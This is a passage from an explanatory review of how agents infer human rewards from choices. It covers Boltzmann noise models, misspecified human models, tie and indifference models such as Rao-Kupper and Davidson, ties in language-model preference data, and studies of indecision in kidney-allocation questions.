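The constants don't depend on the person, so the true explanation can never be much simpler than the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is probably much more complicated, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes, and a program can reproduce the behaviour without that information.

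An agent that assumed people act perfectly would conclude that they want to do exactly what they already do, mistakes included, while one that assumed they always do the opposite of what they want would try to stop them doing any of it. Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem, because their answers are also behaviour and the same three explanations fit them.

Solving this problem requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which link behaviour to values and cannot be learned from observation alone. The Boltzmann model contains one, because it fixes the planner in advance. A weaker assumption is that people make the same kinds of mistake across tasks, including some in which the agent knows the reward. Another is that people are usually right when they call one of their own choices a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time,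 but someone has to build them into the agent.

Any assumed pattern of human error will be slightly wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake in it affects the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan constructed biases that barely change a person's behaviour but make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But they also proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. The main condition is, roughly, that rewards far from the best-fitting one must explain the behaviour noticeably worse.

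A single comparison shows how both results can hold. If a person picks A with probability $p$, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ implies a reward gap of $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Raising $p$ from 0.999 to 0.9999 hardly changes the person's behaviour but increases the gap from 6.9 to 9.2, and the gap grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Near $p = 0.5$, a change of 0.01 in $p$ moves the gap by only about 0.04. The Boltzmann formula therefore estimates the size of a preference fairly reliably when the choice is close, but poorly when nearly all the answers are the same.

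### Making do with a rough model

Supporters of the Boltzmann model need it only to lead to roughly the right reward, even if it is false. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether an agent could infer a reward well enough if it learned $\beta$ from data. They gave a simulated person four known reward functions and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The agent chose the $\beta$ that made this feedback most probable, then used it to interpret five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. For comparisons with a reward gap of 1, the best-fitting $\beta$ is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so someone who gets 15 out of 20 right has a $\beta$ of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

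Each simulated person was short-sighted, paid attention only to the most intense moments of an experience, or was too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. The researchers compared an agent that fitted $\beta$ with one that assumed $\beta = 1$ and one that knew the bias exactly. With demonstrations, fitting $\beta$ improved the learned reward for the first two biases but not for optimism, and the learned reward was often still much worse than that of the agent that knew the bias.

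They traced the difference partly to whether one value of $\beta$ carries over between tasks. The best-fitting value was nearly the same across rewards for short-sighted people but varied for optimists. Even so, at one severe level of short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model matched the behaviour almost perfectly, but the agent using it did worse than the agent that knew the bias. This happened because nearly every candidate reward fit the behaviour equally well, which is a small-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

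In the study with seven people, Ghosal and colleagues fitted $\beta$ on four reward functions and tested it on a fifth. Using the fitted $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations and did not worsen learning from comparisons. The benefit was particularly large when the agent could choose which kind of feedback to request.

So an agent can use a fitted $\beta$ to judge how far to trust people's answers, but not to detect which way they are biased. In the bright-picture example, people might choose the wrong outcome 60% of the time during calibration, which no positive $\beta$ can describe. Unless negative values are allowed, the best fit is zero, and the agent learns nothing from the answers. A negative $\beta$ would reverse correct answers to other questions. Calibration also requires people to adopt somebody else's reward temporarily, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult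 outside the laboratory.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied decisions in which people don't know the facts. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so we learn nothing from that decision about how an official weighs freedom against public health. We learn more when the traveller has symptoms and no test result. Let $q$ be the probability that the traveller is ill, $c$ the loss from detaining a healthy person, and $1-c$ the loss from releasing an ill one. The expected loss is $c(1-q)$ from detaining the traveller and $(1-c)q$ from releasing them, so the official should detain whenever $q \ge c$.

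An observer who sees enough decisions can find $c$ from the probability of illness at which the official switches from releasing travellers to detaining them. An official who detains travellers at a 20% chance of illness but not at 10% has a $c$ between 0.1 and 0.2, and so treats releasing an ill person as four to nine times as bad as detaining a healthy one. To find $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, the observer needs a number of decisions proportional to $1/(p_c\,\varepsilon)$, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If every case is clear-cut, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

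Laidlaw and Russell extend this to people who decide badly, for instance by ignoring part of the evidence. The observer can still recover $c$ exactly in some such cases, even without knowing what the person ignored. This counters the claim that patterned errors hide people's preferences, but it depends on another normative assumption, that people make the best decision their limited set of rules allows. The observer must also know the true probabilities.

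An agent that asks questions could use the same idea. In one of the proofs by Knox and colleagues, a person can take a safe reward of 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Whether the prize is 9 or 11, they rank winning first, the safe reward second and losing last. Only the prize of 11 makes the gamble worth taking, so the agent can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the person would gamble, but not by asking them to rank the outcomes.

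### One β for each feature

The newest work keeps the Boltzmann formula but gives it more detail. In the October 2026 method by Merker and colleagues, the robot sets each feature's $\beta$ anew for every query, and the chance that the person picks movement A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, [\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)]\big)}.$$

Here $\phi_l$ is the value of a feature, such as distance from the laptop, and $w_l$ is how much the person cares about it. The robot asks the person to concentrate on the features it is unsure about. It then sets $\beta_l$ to a fixed positive value for those features and to zero for the others, instead of estimating it from the answers.

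There is good reason not to estimate them, since only the product $\beta_l w_l$ appears in the formula. The answers therefore can't be used to tell whether a person doesn't care about the laptop or isn't attending to it, the same ambiguity that Merker and colleagues found in demonstrations in their earlier paper. This is the planner–reward problem reduced to a single product, and the assumption that people follow the robot's instructions resolves it.

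That assumption mattered a great deal in the earlier paper's study, in which 12 people guided a real robot arm by hand. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale. When it only asked for more demonstrations, the reward got worse by 0.018. But Merker and colleagues had assumed that people attended to the neglected feature only when the robot named it. When they assumed this in both cases, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. That interpretation was probably right, because participants mostly reported emphasising the feature the robot had named.

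Directing people's attention also has a drawback. In the October paper's simulations, people who looked only at the named features gave useful answers at first, but their answers did not show the robot how to balance those features against the rest. Adding such instructions to the standard method eventually made it perform worse than when people considered everything. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instructions as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

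Another possible defence is to collect several kinds of feedback and hope that they don't all fail together. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) present a system that learns one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the agent, each with its own response model. They then made the response models wrong. Simulated people answered comparisons with a $\beta$ of 0.01 while the system assumed 5, and gave demonstrations with a $\beta$ of 0.1 while it assumed 10. The ratings contained noise that the system didn't account for, and people were much less inclined to stop the agent than the system assumed. The table gives scores before and after each change in two small grid worlds, where 100 is near-optimal behaviour and 0 is random.

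| Wrong assumption about | Cliff world, this feedback only | Cliff world, all four kinds | Sparse-reward world, this feedback only | Sparse-reward world, all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
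| All four | n/a | 100 → 43 | n/a | 100 → 50 |

These are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points, but the overall pattern is clear. Combining the feedback largely protected the system against wrong assumptions about comparisons, ratings and stops, but not about demonstrations, even though the system had only one demonstration in each world. An assumed $\beta$ of 10 presumably gave that demonstration far too much influence.

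The comparison test doesn't settle the argument about patterned errors, though. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, people's answers are almost random, so their errors tend to cancel out over the 64 comparisons in each of these worlds. Errors that consistently favoured the brighter picture would not cancel out. Baur and colleagues simulated all of their feedback and left the biases of real people to future work. A person who is short-sighted when giving demonstrations may well be short-sighted in comparisons and ratings too, and then all the feedback is wrong in the same direction.

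## Letting people answer "about equal"

In the models so far, people who find two options equally good have to pick one anyway. One fix is to offer a third answer, "about equal". The agent's response model then needs a probability for that answer. Researchers usually assume that people give it when the difference in reward is too small for them to notice.

### From coffee cups to a threshold

Theories of preference generally assume that indifference is transitive, so someone indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, must be indifferent between x and z. Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) dropped that assumption. His example, quoted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If this person is given 401 cups, starting at one cube and each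 with a hundredth of a cube more than the last, they will be indifferent between any cup and the next one but will prefer the first cup to the last.

An agent that took "about equal" to mean "exactly equal" could chain 400 such answers together and conclude that one cube is as good as five, which the person has already denied. All it should conclude is that neighbouring cups differ by less than the person can notice. Luce's name for preferences with this structure is a semiorder. Scott and Suppes later proved that preferences over a finite set of options form a semiorder exactly when there is a utility function $u$ and a positive threshold $\delta$ such that

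$$x \succ y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta.$$

If each extra cube lowers the coffee's utility by 1 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the person notices a difference only between cups that differ by more than half a cube.

In this version, the same pair of cups always gets the same answer. Rao and Kupper added noise in 1967. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges cannot detect small differences, so a judge declares a tie whenever the difference they perceive falls below a threshold.

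The formula follows from the earlier derivation of the Boltzmann model. Write $d$ for the scaled difference $\beta(r(A) - r(B))$. With Gumbel noise, the person perceives a difference of $d + \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_B$. They answer A if this exceeds $\delta$, B if it is below $-\delta$, and "about equal" otherwise. The integral is the same as before, with $d - \delta$ in place of $d$:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta - d}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + d}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = 1 - P(A) - P(B).$$

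In 1970, Davidson proposed a different formula, because Rao and Kupper's violates Luce's independence axiom. At $d = 2$, a threshold of 1 raises the odds of A against B from 7.4 to 1 to about 15 to 1, although under the axiom a third answer should leave them unchanged. Davidson kept the axiom and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of A and B. The three answers then have probabilities in the ratio

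$$e^{\beta r(A)} \;:\; e^{\beta r(B)} \;:\; \nu\sqrt{e^{\beta r(A)}\,e^{\beta r(B)}},$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend this to three or more options. They also point out that in a tournament where everyone plays everyone else equally often, Davidson's model ranks the players exactly as a league table would, with two points for a win and one for a draw.

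The axiom doesn't seem to fit here, though. Most people who would use an "about equal" button would otherwise have guessed, and guesses are wrong unusually often. Removing those guesses should make the remaining answers more reliable, as it does in Rao and Kupper's model.

Krishnan (1977), in *Incorporating Thresholds of Indifference in Probabilistic Choice Models*, added a threshold of this kind to the binary logit, the economists' name for the two-option Boltzmann model. He called the threshold the minimum perceivable difference. He tested the model on how travellers got to the commuter rail service between Lindenwold, New Jersey, and Philadelphia. For travellers whose data he had not used for fitting, the model with the threshold predicted choices significantly better than the ordinary logit did. This evidence comes from real decisions, but choosing how to get to a station is different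 from answering a robot's questions.

### What the answer tells an agent

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, brought Krishnan's threshold into robotics. They write the probability of a tie as

$$P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B),$$

with $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ as above. This is the same quantity as $1 - P(A) - P(B)$ in a more convenient form. When $\delta$ is zero, the tie disappears and the ordinary Boltzmann model returns. Their main formulas leave out $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1, but their appendix allows for it.

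The table gives the probabilities for $\delta = 1$, the value they used in most of their simulations.

| Scaled difference d | A | About equal | B | A, if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 88% |
| 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 98% |

Because of the noise, the threshold is far from a sharp cut-off. People who value the options equally still name a favourite more than half the time, and when the true difference is twice the threshold, 22% of answers are still "about equal".

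In the happy-video case, A is happy people and B is recordings. With $\beta = 2$ and a reward gap of 1, $d$ is 2 under $H_1$ and −2 under $H_2$. "About equal" has a probability of 0.22 under both, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Under a third hypothesis, $H_3$, A and B are equally good and "about equal" has a probability of 0.46. Each such answer therefore roughly doubles the odds of $H_3$ against either of the others. If $H_3$ starts with a probability of 10%, one answer raises it to 19%. Ten in a row multiply its odds by about 1,560. But an agent that never generated $H_3$ learns nothing from any number of these answers.

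In the product form of the tie probability, the factor $e^{2\delta} - 1$ is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels when the agent compares them. One "about equal" therefore has exactly the same effect on the posterior as one A and one B. An agent that offers the third answer can learn from one reply what it would otherwise have to learn from two contradictory ones.

These conclusions depend on the tie model. If we set Davidson's $\nu$ so that equally good options again tie 46% of the time, his formula predicts 36% ties at $d = 2$. An "about equal" answer would then multiply the odds of $H_3$ by only 1.3.

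### Choosing questions that people can answer

A robot can also avoid asking about differences that people can't see. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, where any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one the person prefers. The question that splits this range most evenly is whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody could give one reliably.

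A popular method called volume removal tends to produce such questions. In Bayes' rule, each answer removes some of the total probability before the rescaling step, and volume removal picks the question expected to remove the most. If $P(q)$ is the robot's probability for answer $q$, averaged over its hypotheses, the expected amount is

$$\sum_q P(q)\,(1 - P(q)) = 1 - \sum_q P(q)^2.$$

With two possible answers, the volume removal score reaches its maximum of ½ when the robot assigns both the same probability. Showing the person the same movement twice guarantees this, because they will pick one at random, so a useless question gets the highest possible score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of options. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because computers search imperfectly for the highest-scoring question and usually settle on a different one.

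Their alternative is to maximise the expected information described earlier, which they call information gain. They rewrite it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty about the answer:

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big].$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits, and $\omega$ is the set of weights in a candidate reward function. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward, which measures how hard the question is for the person. A good question has a large first term and a small second one.

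Suppose the agent in the happy-video case gives $H_1$ and $H_2$ even odds. Volume removal scores "happy people or recordings?" at ½, the same as a choice between two identical films. For the identical films, the agent and the person are each uncertain about the answer by one bit, so the information gain is zero. For the happy-video question, the agent is uncertain by one bit and the person by 0.53, so the gain is 0.47 bits. Offering "about equal" with $\delta = 1$ raises this to 0.52 bits. The agent loses 22% of the answers to ties, but the other answers become reliable enough to more than make up for the loss.

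The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Each question has a penalty $c(Q)$ for the person's time or the difficulty of understanding the options. The robot asks the question with the largest value of $I - c(Q)$, and stops when that value is negative. It doesn't need to plan several questions ahead, because earlier answers can only reduce the information a later question is expected to add. If no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions will be. This assumes that the person's answers are independent once the reward is fixed, so it may fail for a person who repeats the same mistake. Somebody also has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

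Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated tasks:

- an abstract system with six state variables and three controls;
- a car driving near another vehicle;
- a robot that tosses an object into baskets;
- a Fetch robot, which has a single arm, reaching among obstacles.

In each task, they simulated 100 people with random reward functions and measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones. Information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four tasks, with or without an "about equal" answer. Allowing that answer consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. It also improved volume removal, since identical options no longer score highest when the robot predicts that people will call them equal.

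The improvement could have come from people no longer having to guess or from the information in the "about equal" answers. To find out which, the researchers reran the simulations and discarded those answers. Learning got worse in the car, tossing and Fetch tasks and hardly changed in the abstract one, so the answers were usually informative. In another test, each simulated person had a different $\delta$ between 0 and 2, which the robot didn't know. It learned more slowly than a robot that knew $\delta$, but still faster than one that forced people to choose.

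The stopping rule also did well. The researchers gave each question a penalty, which was smaller when the options differed mainly in one feature. They tuned the penalties on 100 simulated people and tested them on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the point where the total information gained, minus the total penalty, was highest.

Simulated people answer as the formula predicts, so these results can't show whether real people do. The researchers also recruited real people, 15 for the car and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. After every question, they rated how easy it was and said whether they could tell the options apart.

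Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the car and tossing tasks, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that they couldn't tell apart. In those two tasks, they also watched the behaviour that each learned reward produced, without knowing which method it came from, and preferred the behaviour from information gain.

But the user studies did not offer the "about equal" option. Participants had to pick one of the two movements even when they couldn't distinguish them. The studies support asking easy questions, but they don't show whether people would use the third answer as the threshold model predicts.

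### Ties in language-model data

Engineers who train language models have often discarded undecided answers. Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to grade how much better the preferred reply was. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the team then treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarded "slightly better" and "marginally better".

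Forcing annotators to choose can also make the inferred difference in reward too small. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, suppose that people follow Rao and Kupper's model but have no tie button, so they toss a coin whenever they would have pressed it. The share of answers that favour A is then $P(A) + \tfrac12 P(\text{equal})$. With $\delta = 1$ and a true difference of 2, that share is 84%, and fitting the Bradley–Terry model to it gives a difference of 1.67.

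The inferred difference always has the right sign, but it is too small. With this $\delta$, small differences shrink by about a fifth, while large ones lose at most 0.43, a small fraction of their size. Changing $\beta$ can't correct this, because it would stretch all the differences by the same factor. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive a correction that engineers can apply to existing data without ties.

They think near-ties are common in such data. In one of their examples, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme they want. Across ten reward models, the average difference between the replies' scores was 0.0027. Datasets with ties labelled by people were scarce, however, so they had language models label the ties to test their tie model.

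Chen and colleagues added both classical tie models to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested it on translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with one reply still marked as the winner, made the results worse. With either tie model, adding the pairs didn't worsen the results, and it kept the trained model closer to the one it started from. For translation, the researchers made the ties by generating 32 versions of each sentence and taking the two with the closest automatic quality scores. The summarisation ties didn't come from undecided people either.

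Liu, Pan and colleagues avoid a threshold altogether. They code a preference for the first reply as 1, a preference for the second as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and minimise

$$-Z\log\sigma(d) - (1-Z)\log\sigma(-d),$$

where $Z$ is the label and $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. A tie therefore counts as half a vote for each reply and pulls the difference towards zero. Finer grades fit in between, so that "slightly better" might be 0.75.

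In the first experiment, a large reward model supplied the labels, at several levels of detail. Adding a "same" label to the two basic ones raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 76.7% to 80.2% for a small Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for a small Gemma model. Moving from three labels to five added less than one percentage point. The second experiment fixed the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. The table gives the accuracy of the reward models trained on them.

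| Share of ties | Llama, familiar data | Llama, unfamiliar data | Gemma, familiar data | Gemma, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that some ties improve learning. That holds for familiar data, but on unfamiliar data the differences between 0% and 75% ties are small and vary in direction. Still, it is striking that replacing three quarters of the clear preferences with ties did so little harm. But if every label is a tie, the model can fit them all by giving every reply the same reward.

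They also argue that Rao and Kupper's model is unnecessarily complicated for this purpose. It adds a parameter to tune, more parameters if there are more grades, and a prediction of how often people will answer "about equal", which a reward model doesn't need. This argument is reasonable for a fixed set of labels, but an agent that chooses its own questions by information gain needs that prediction to calculate how much information a question would provide.

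Their method relies on an assumption they call the wisdom of the crowd: the average label across annotators must equal the share of the population that prefers the first reply. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it. By the same logic, "same" means that people would split evenly, so an annotator could correctly choose it even when everyone has a strong opinion about the pair. Under the threshold model, "about equal" describes one person's view of two options, so the same label can mean different things in the two methods.

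Papers from 2026 continue to use both graded preference scales and tie models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses a scale with zero in the middle and several strengths of preference on either side, and trains the reward model so that both the sign and the size of the reward difference match the label. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, uses a tie model with a threshold. It reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs sizeable differences in reward, and that the tie model clusters those differences near zero.

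The tie parameter in *Reward Lightning* corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 1.6, at which equally good options tie two thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues assumed that they tie half the time, which makes $\delta$ about 1.1 in Rao and Kupper's model, and Bıyık and colleagues used a $\delta$ of 1. All three set the value by hand. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* estimates thresholds from surveys that include an indifference option, and lets them vary with the person and the conditions of the choice. An agent that assumes one $\delta$ for everyone will overestimate how strongly a tie indicates equality when the annotator is cautious, or presses "about equal" because they are torn between two very different options.

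## When people cannot or will not decide

Indecision means declining to pick either option, for any reason, and an abstention is an indecisive answer that the agent accepts. People may decline to choose because the options look too similar, because both are bad, because both are good, or because there is a strong case for each. The threshold model allows for only the first of these reasons. An agent that reads every abstention as "about equal" will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion about the reward.

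*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) gathers explanations of indecision from psychology, philosophy and economics. Shoppers may buy nothing when no product appeals to them enough. People choosing between two things they value highly may avoid deciding because the choice is painful. Someone facing a moral choice may not want to "play god" and may prefer to leave the decision to somebody else. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds people who have no opinion. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's judgements.) People without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, so a question that forces a choice doesn't reveal that they have none.

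The reason matters because it changes what the agent should infer and what it should do next.

| Why the person declines | What this suggests about the rewards | A sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| The options are too similar | They are close together | Pick either |
| Both options are bad | Both are low | Look for a third option |
| Both options are good | Both are high | Pick either |
| There is a strong case for each | Large considerations pull in opposite directions | Hold off, and ask about those considerations |
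| The person has no opinion, or doesn't want the responsibility | Very little | Ask someone else |

### Coin flips and kidneys

McElfresh and colleagues tested whether undecided people see the options as equal. They asked people online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and told them the other patient would probably die within a year. The participants knew each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. Everyone answered the same 15 questions, but 62 people could answer "flip a coin" and 60 had to pick a patient.

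For each question, the majority patient is the one who got more votes, who turned out to be the same patient in both groups.

| Group | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | n/a |

In the forced group, the majority patient got 83% of the votes. If undecided people were no different from everyone else, we could discard the coin flips in the other group and get about the same share, but we get 581 out of 655, or 89%. If undecided people had no leaning, we could count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient, but that gives 718.5 out of 930, or 77%. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both methods with a chi-squared test (p < 0.01). The test treats votes as independent although each person cast 15 of them, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.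 Still, discarding the coin flips gives the majority patient a larger share than forcing does on 13 of the 15 questions.

Both methods fail because undecided people also lean toward the majority patient, but less strongly than the others. If the two groups were otherwise alike, forcing the first group to choose would have given that patient about 776 of the group's 930 votes, 195 more than the patient actually got. About 71% of the 275 coin flips would therefore have become votes for that patient.

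McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people don't flip coins only when the options are equivalent. The totals don't quite show this, because Rao and Kupper's threshold model predicts the same pattern. With a threshold of 1 and a scaled difference of 2, people who have to choose pick the better option 88% of the time. Discarding ties raises that to 94%, and splitting them evenly lowers it to 84%. So the totals rule out the possibility that undecided people are perfectly neutral, and they count against Davidson's formula, under which discarding ties leaves the shares unchanged. But people could still be flipping a coin when the difference seems small.

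The answers to individual questions are harder to explain with the threshold model. On two questions, the forced group split 54 to 6. In the group that could flip a coin, 8 people did so on one of these questions and 35 on the other. If everyone had the same reward function and threshold, the same split should mean the same difference in reward, and therefore about the same number of coin flips.

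McElfresh and colleagues describe a case that may explain this. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker, but when they can flip a coin, most of them do. An agent that saw only the forced answers and used the Boltzmann model would conclude that one weekly drink makes a large difference to who should live. It seems more likely that people easily see which patient has the advantage but think it is much too small to matter.

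It is also debatable whether choosing a coin flip is indecision, since someone may have firmly decided that both patients deserve an equal chance. McElfresh and colleagues treat the coin flip as a preference not to decide, but acknowledge this other interpretation. If it is right, the agent should choose the patient by lottery rather than by convenience.

### Several models of the same answer

In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues showed each person 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. They kept 132 people in each group after excluding those who failed attention checks by giving a kidney to a dead patient. In the group that could flip a coin, they also set aside 26 people who never did, which left 106 in that group.

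The researchers then fitted several models of indecision to each person separately. In each model, the person scores all three responses (A, B and the coin), and the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ turns the scores into probabilities. The models differ only in how they calculate the scores. In the table, $u$ is the value the person places on a patient, $u_n$ is the part of that value due to feature $n$, and $\lambda$ is a personal threshold. The score for B is the score for A with the patients swapped. The last column gives the number of people whose held-out answers each model predicted best.

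| Reason for flipping a coin | Score for A | Score for the coin | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | $u(A) - u(B)$ | $\lambda$ | 29 |
| Large difference | $u(A) - u(B)$ | $2\lvert u(A) - u(B)\rvert - \lambda$ | 11 |
| Both bad | $u(A)$ | $\lambda$ | 8 |
| Both good | $u(A)$ | $2\min\{u(A), u(B)\} - \lambda$ | 22 |
| No dominant option | $\min_n\,[u_n(A) - u_n(B)]$ | $\lambda$ | 0 |

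A neural network was best for another 30 people, the ordinary logit model for 5 and random answering for 1.

An agent that assumes the wrong one of these models can draw badly wrong conclusions. Suppose it considers three hypotheses equally likely: both options are worth 2, both are worth −2, or one is worth 2 and the other −2. The person then flips a coin. Under the small-difference model with $\lambda = 1$, the probability that both options are bad rises from 33% to 48%. Under the both-bad model with $\lambda = 0$, it rises to 81%, and under the both-good model with $\lambda = 0$, it falls to 7%.

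No model fit everyone, and McElfresh and colleagues conclude that different people are undecided for different reasons. That may well be true, but the counts are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The researchers fitted each model to only 20 of a person's answers and tested it on another 20, and the models performed almost equally well. The both-good model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 44%, compared with 43% for small difference, 41% for the ordinary logit model and 33% for random answering. With so little data, different models could fit different people best by chance, even if everyone reasoned the same way. When the researchers fitted models to 100 people together to predict how the whole population would answer, the small-difference model did as well as a mixture of two models with different reasons for being undecided.

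It is odd that the large-difference model did as well as it did, since people seem to have no reason to flip a coin when one patient is clearly better. The researchers included it only for completeness and were surprised that it fit anyone.

The model with no dominant option is the paper's only model of conflict, meaning indecision that arises because strong considerations favour each option. It was not the best model for anyone, but it describes only an extreme form of conflict. Roughly, the person flips a coin unless one patient is better on every feature, so a trivial disadvantage in drinking can cancel a forty-year advantage in age.

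### Indifferent or torn

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model conflict in a more graded way. They suppose that a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting their family. Each priority $j$ has a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights add up to one. For a given query, $\delta_j$ measures how strongly priority $j$ favours A over B, and is negative if it favours B. The ordinary approach adds up all the $\omega_j\delta_j$, so that opposing considerations cancel. Flanigan and Si keep the case for each option separate:

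$$s_A = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s_B = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0).$$

The total strength of the evidence is $r = s_A + s_B$, and the margin between the two sides is $\kappa = s_A - s_B$. Two thresholds, $\tau_r$ and $\tau_\kappa$, then determine the person's state of mind:

- If $r < \tau_r$, the person is indifferent, because no priority gives much reason to choose either option.
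- If $r \ge \tau_r$ and $|\kappa| < \tau_\kappa r$, the person is in conflict, because the evidence is strong but neither side has a large enough share of it.
- Otherwise, the person has decided.

Their example of indifference is choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and their example of conflict is choosing whether it should hit your mother or a thousand strangers. Suppose both thresholds are 0.25. The sandwich and the bag might have scores of 0.02 and 0.01, so $r$ is only 0.03. Saving your mother might score 0.50 and saving the strangers 0.45, so $r$ is 0.95, and the margin of 0.05 is well below the required 0.24. The Boltzmann model uses only the margin, which is close to zero in both cases, so it predicts nearly random answers to both.

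When the evidence is strong enough, answers follow Rao and Kupper's tie formula, with a threshold that grows in proportion to $r$. People therefore need a larger margin before they choose an option when more is at stake. If both thresholds are zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

This may also explain some of the kidney results. Without noise, a person following the both-good model would flip a coin when the value of the worse patient exceeded $\lambda$ by more than the gap between the two patients. This requires a good case for each patient and that the two be close in value. Flanigan and Si describe their version of conflict as a hybrid of the both-good and small-difference models. So some of the 22 people whom the both-good model fit best may have been torn, even though the no-dominant-option model fit nobody.

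For more direct evidence, Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of earlier interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney choices. One participant, choosing between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent and a patient who would live twenty more years and had none, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews, but only 8 people showed them on at least two choices. The signs included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", so 18 is a high estimate of how many people were undecided.

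A person may also be unable to answer because the question leaves out something that matters to them. Flanigan and Si imagine someone who wants two goods shared evenly between two people but leans slightly towards the first. If an agent asks about each good separately, without saying who gets the other one, this person cannot answer "it depends" and might favour the first recipient both times. The agent would then conclude that the first recipient should get everything, which the person would consider almost as bad as giving everything to the second. Asking more questions about single goods would not correct the mistake.

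### Forcing undecided people to choose

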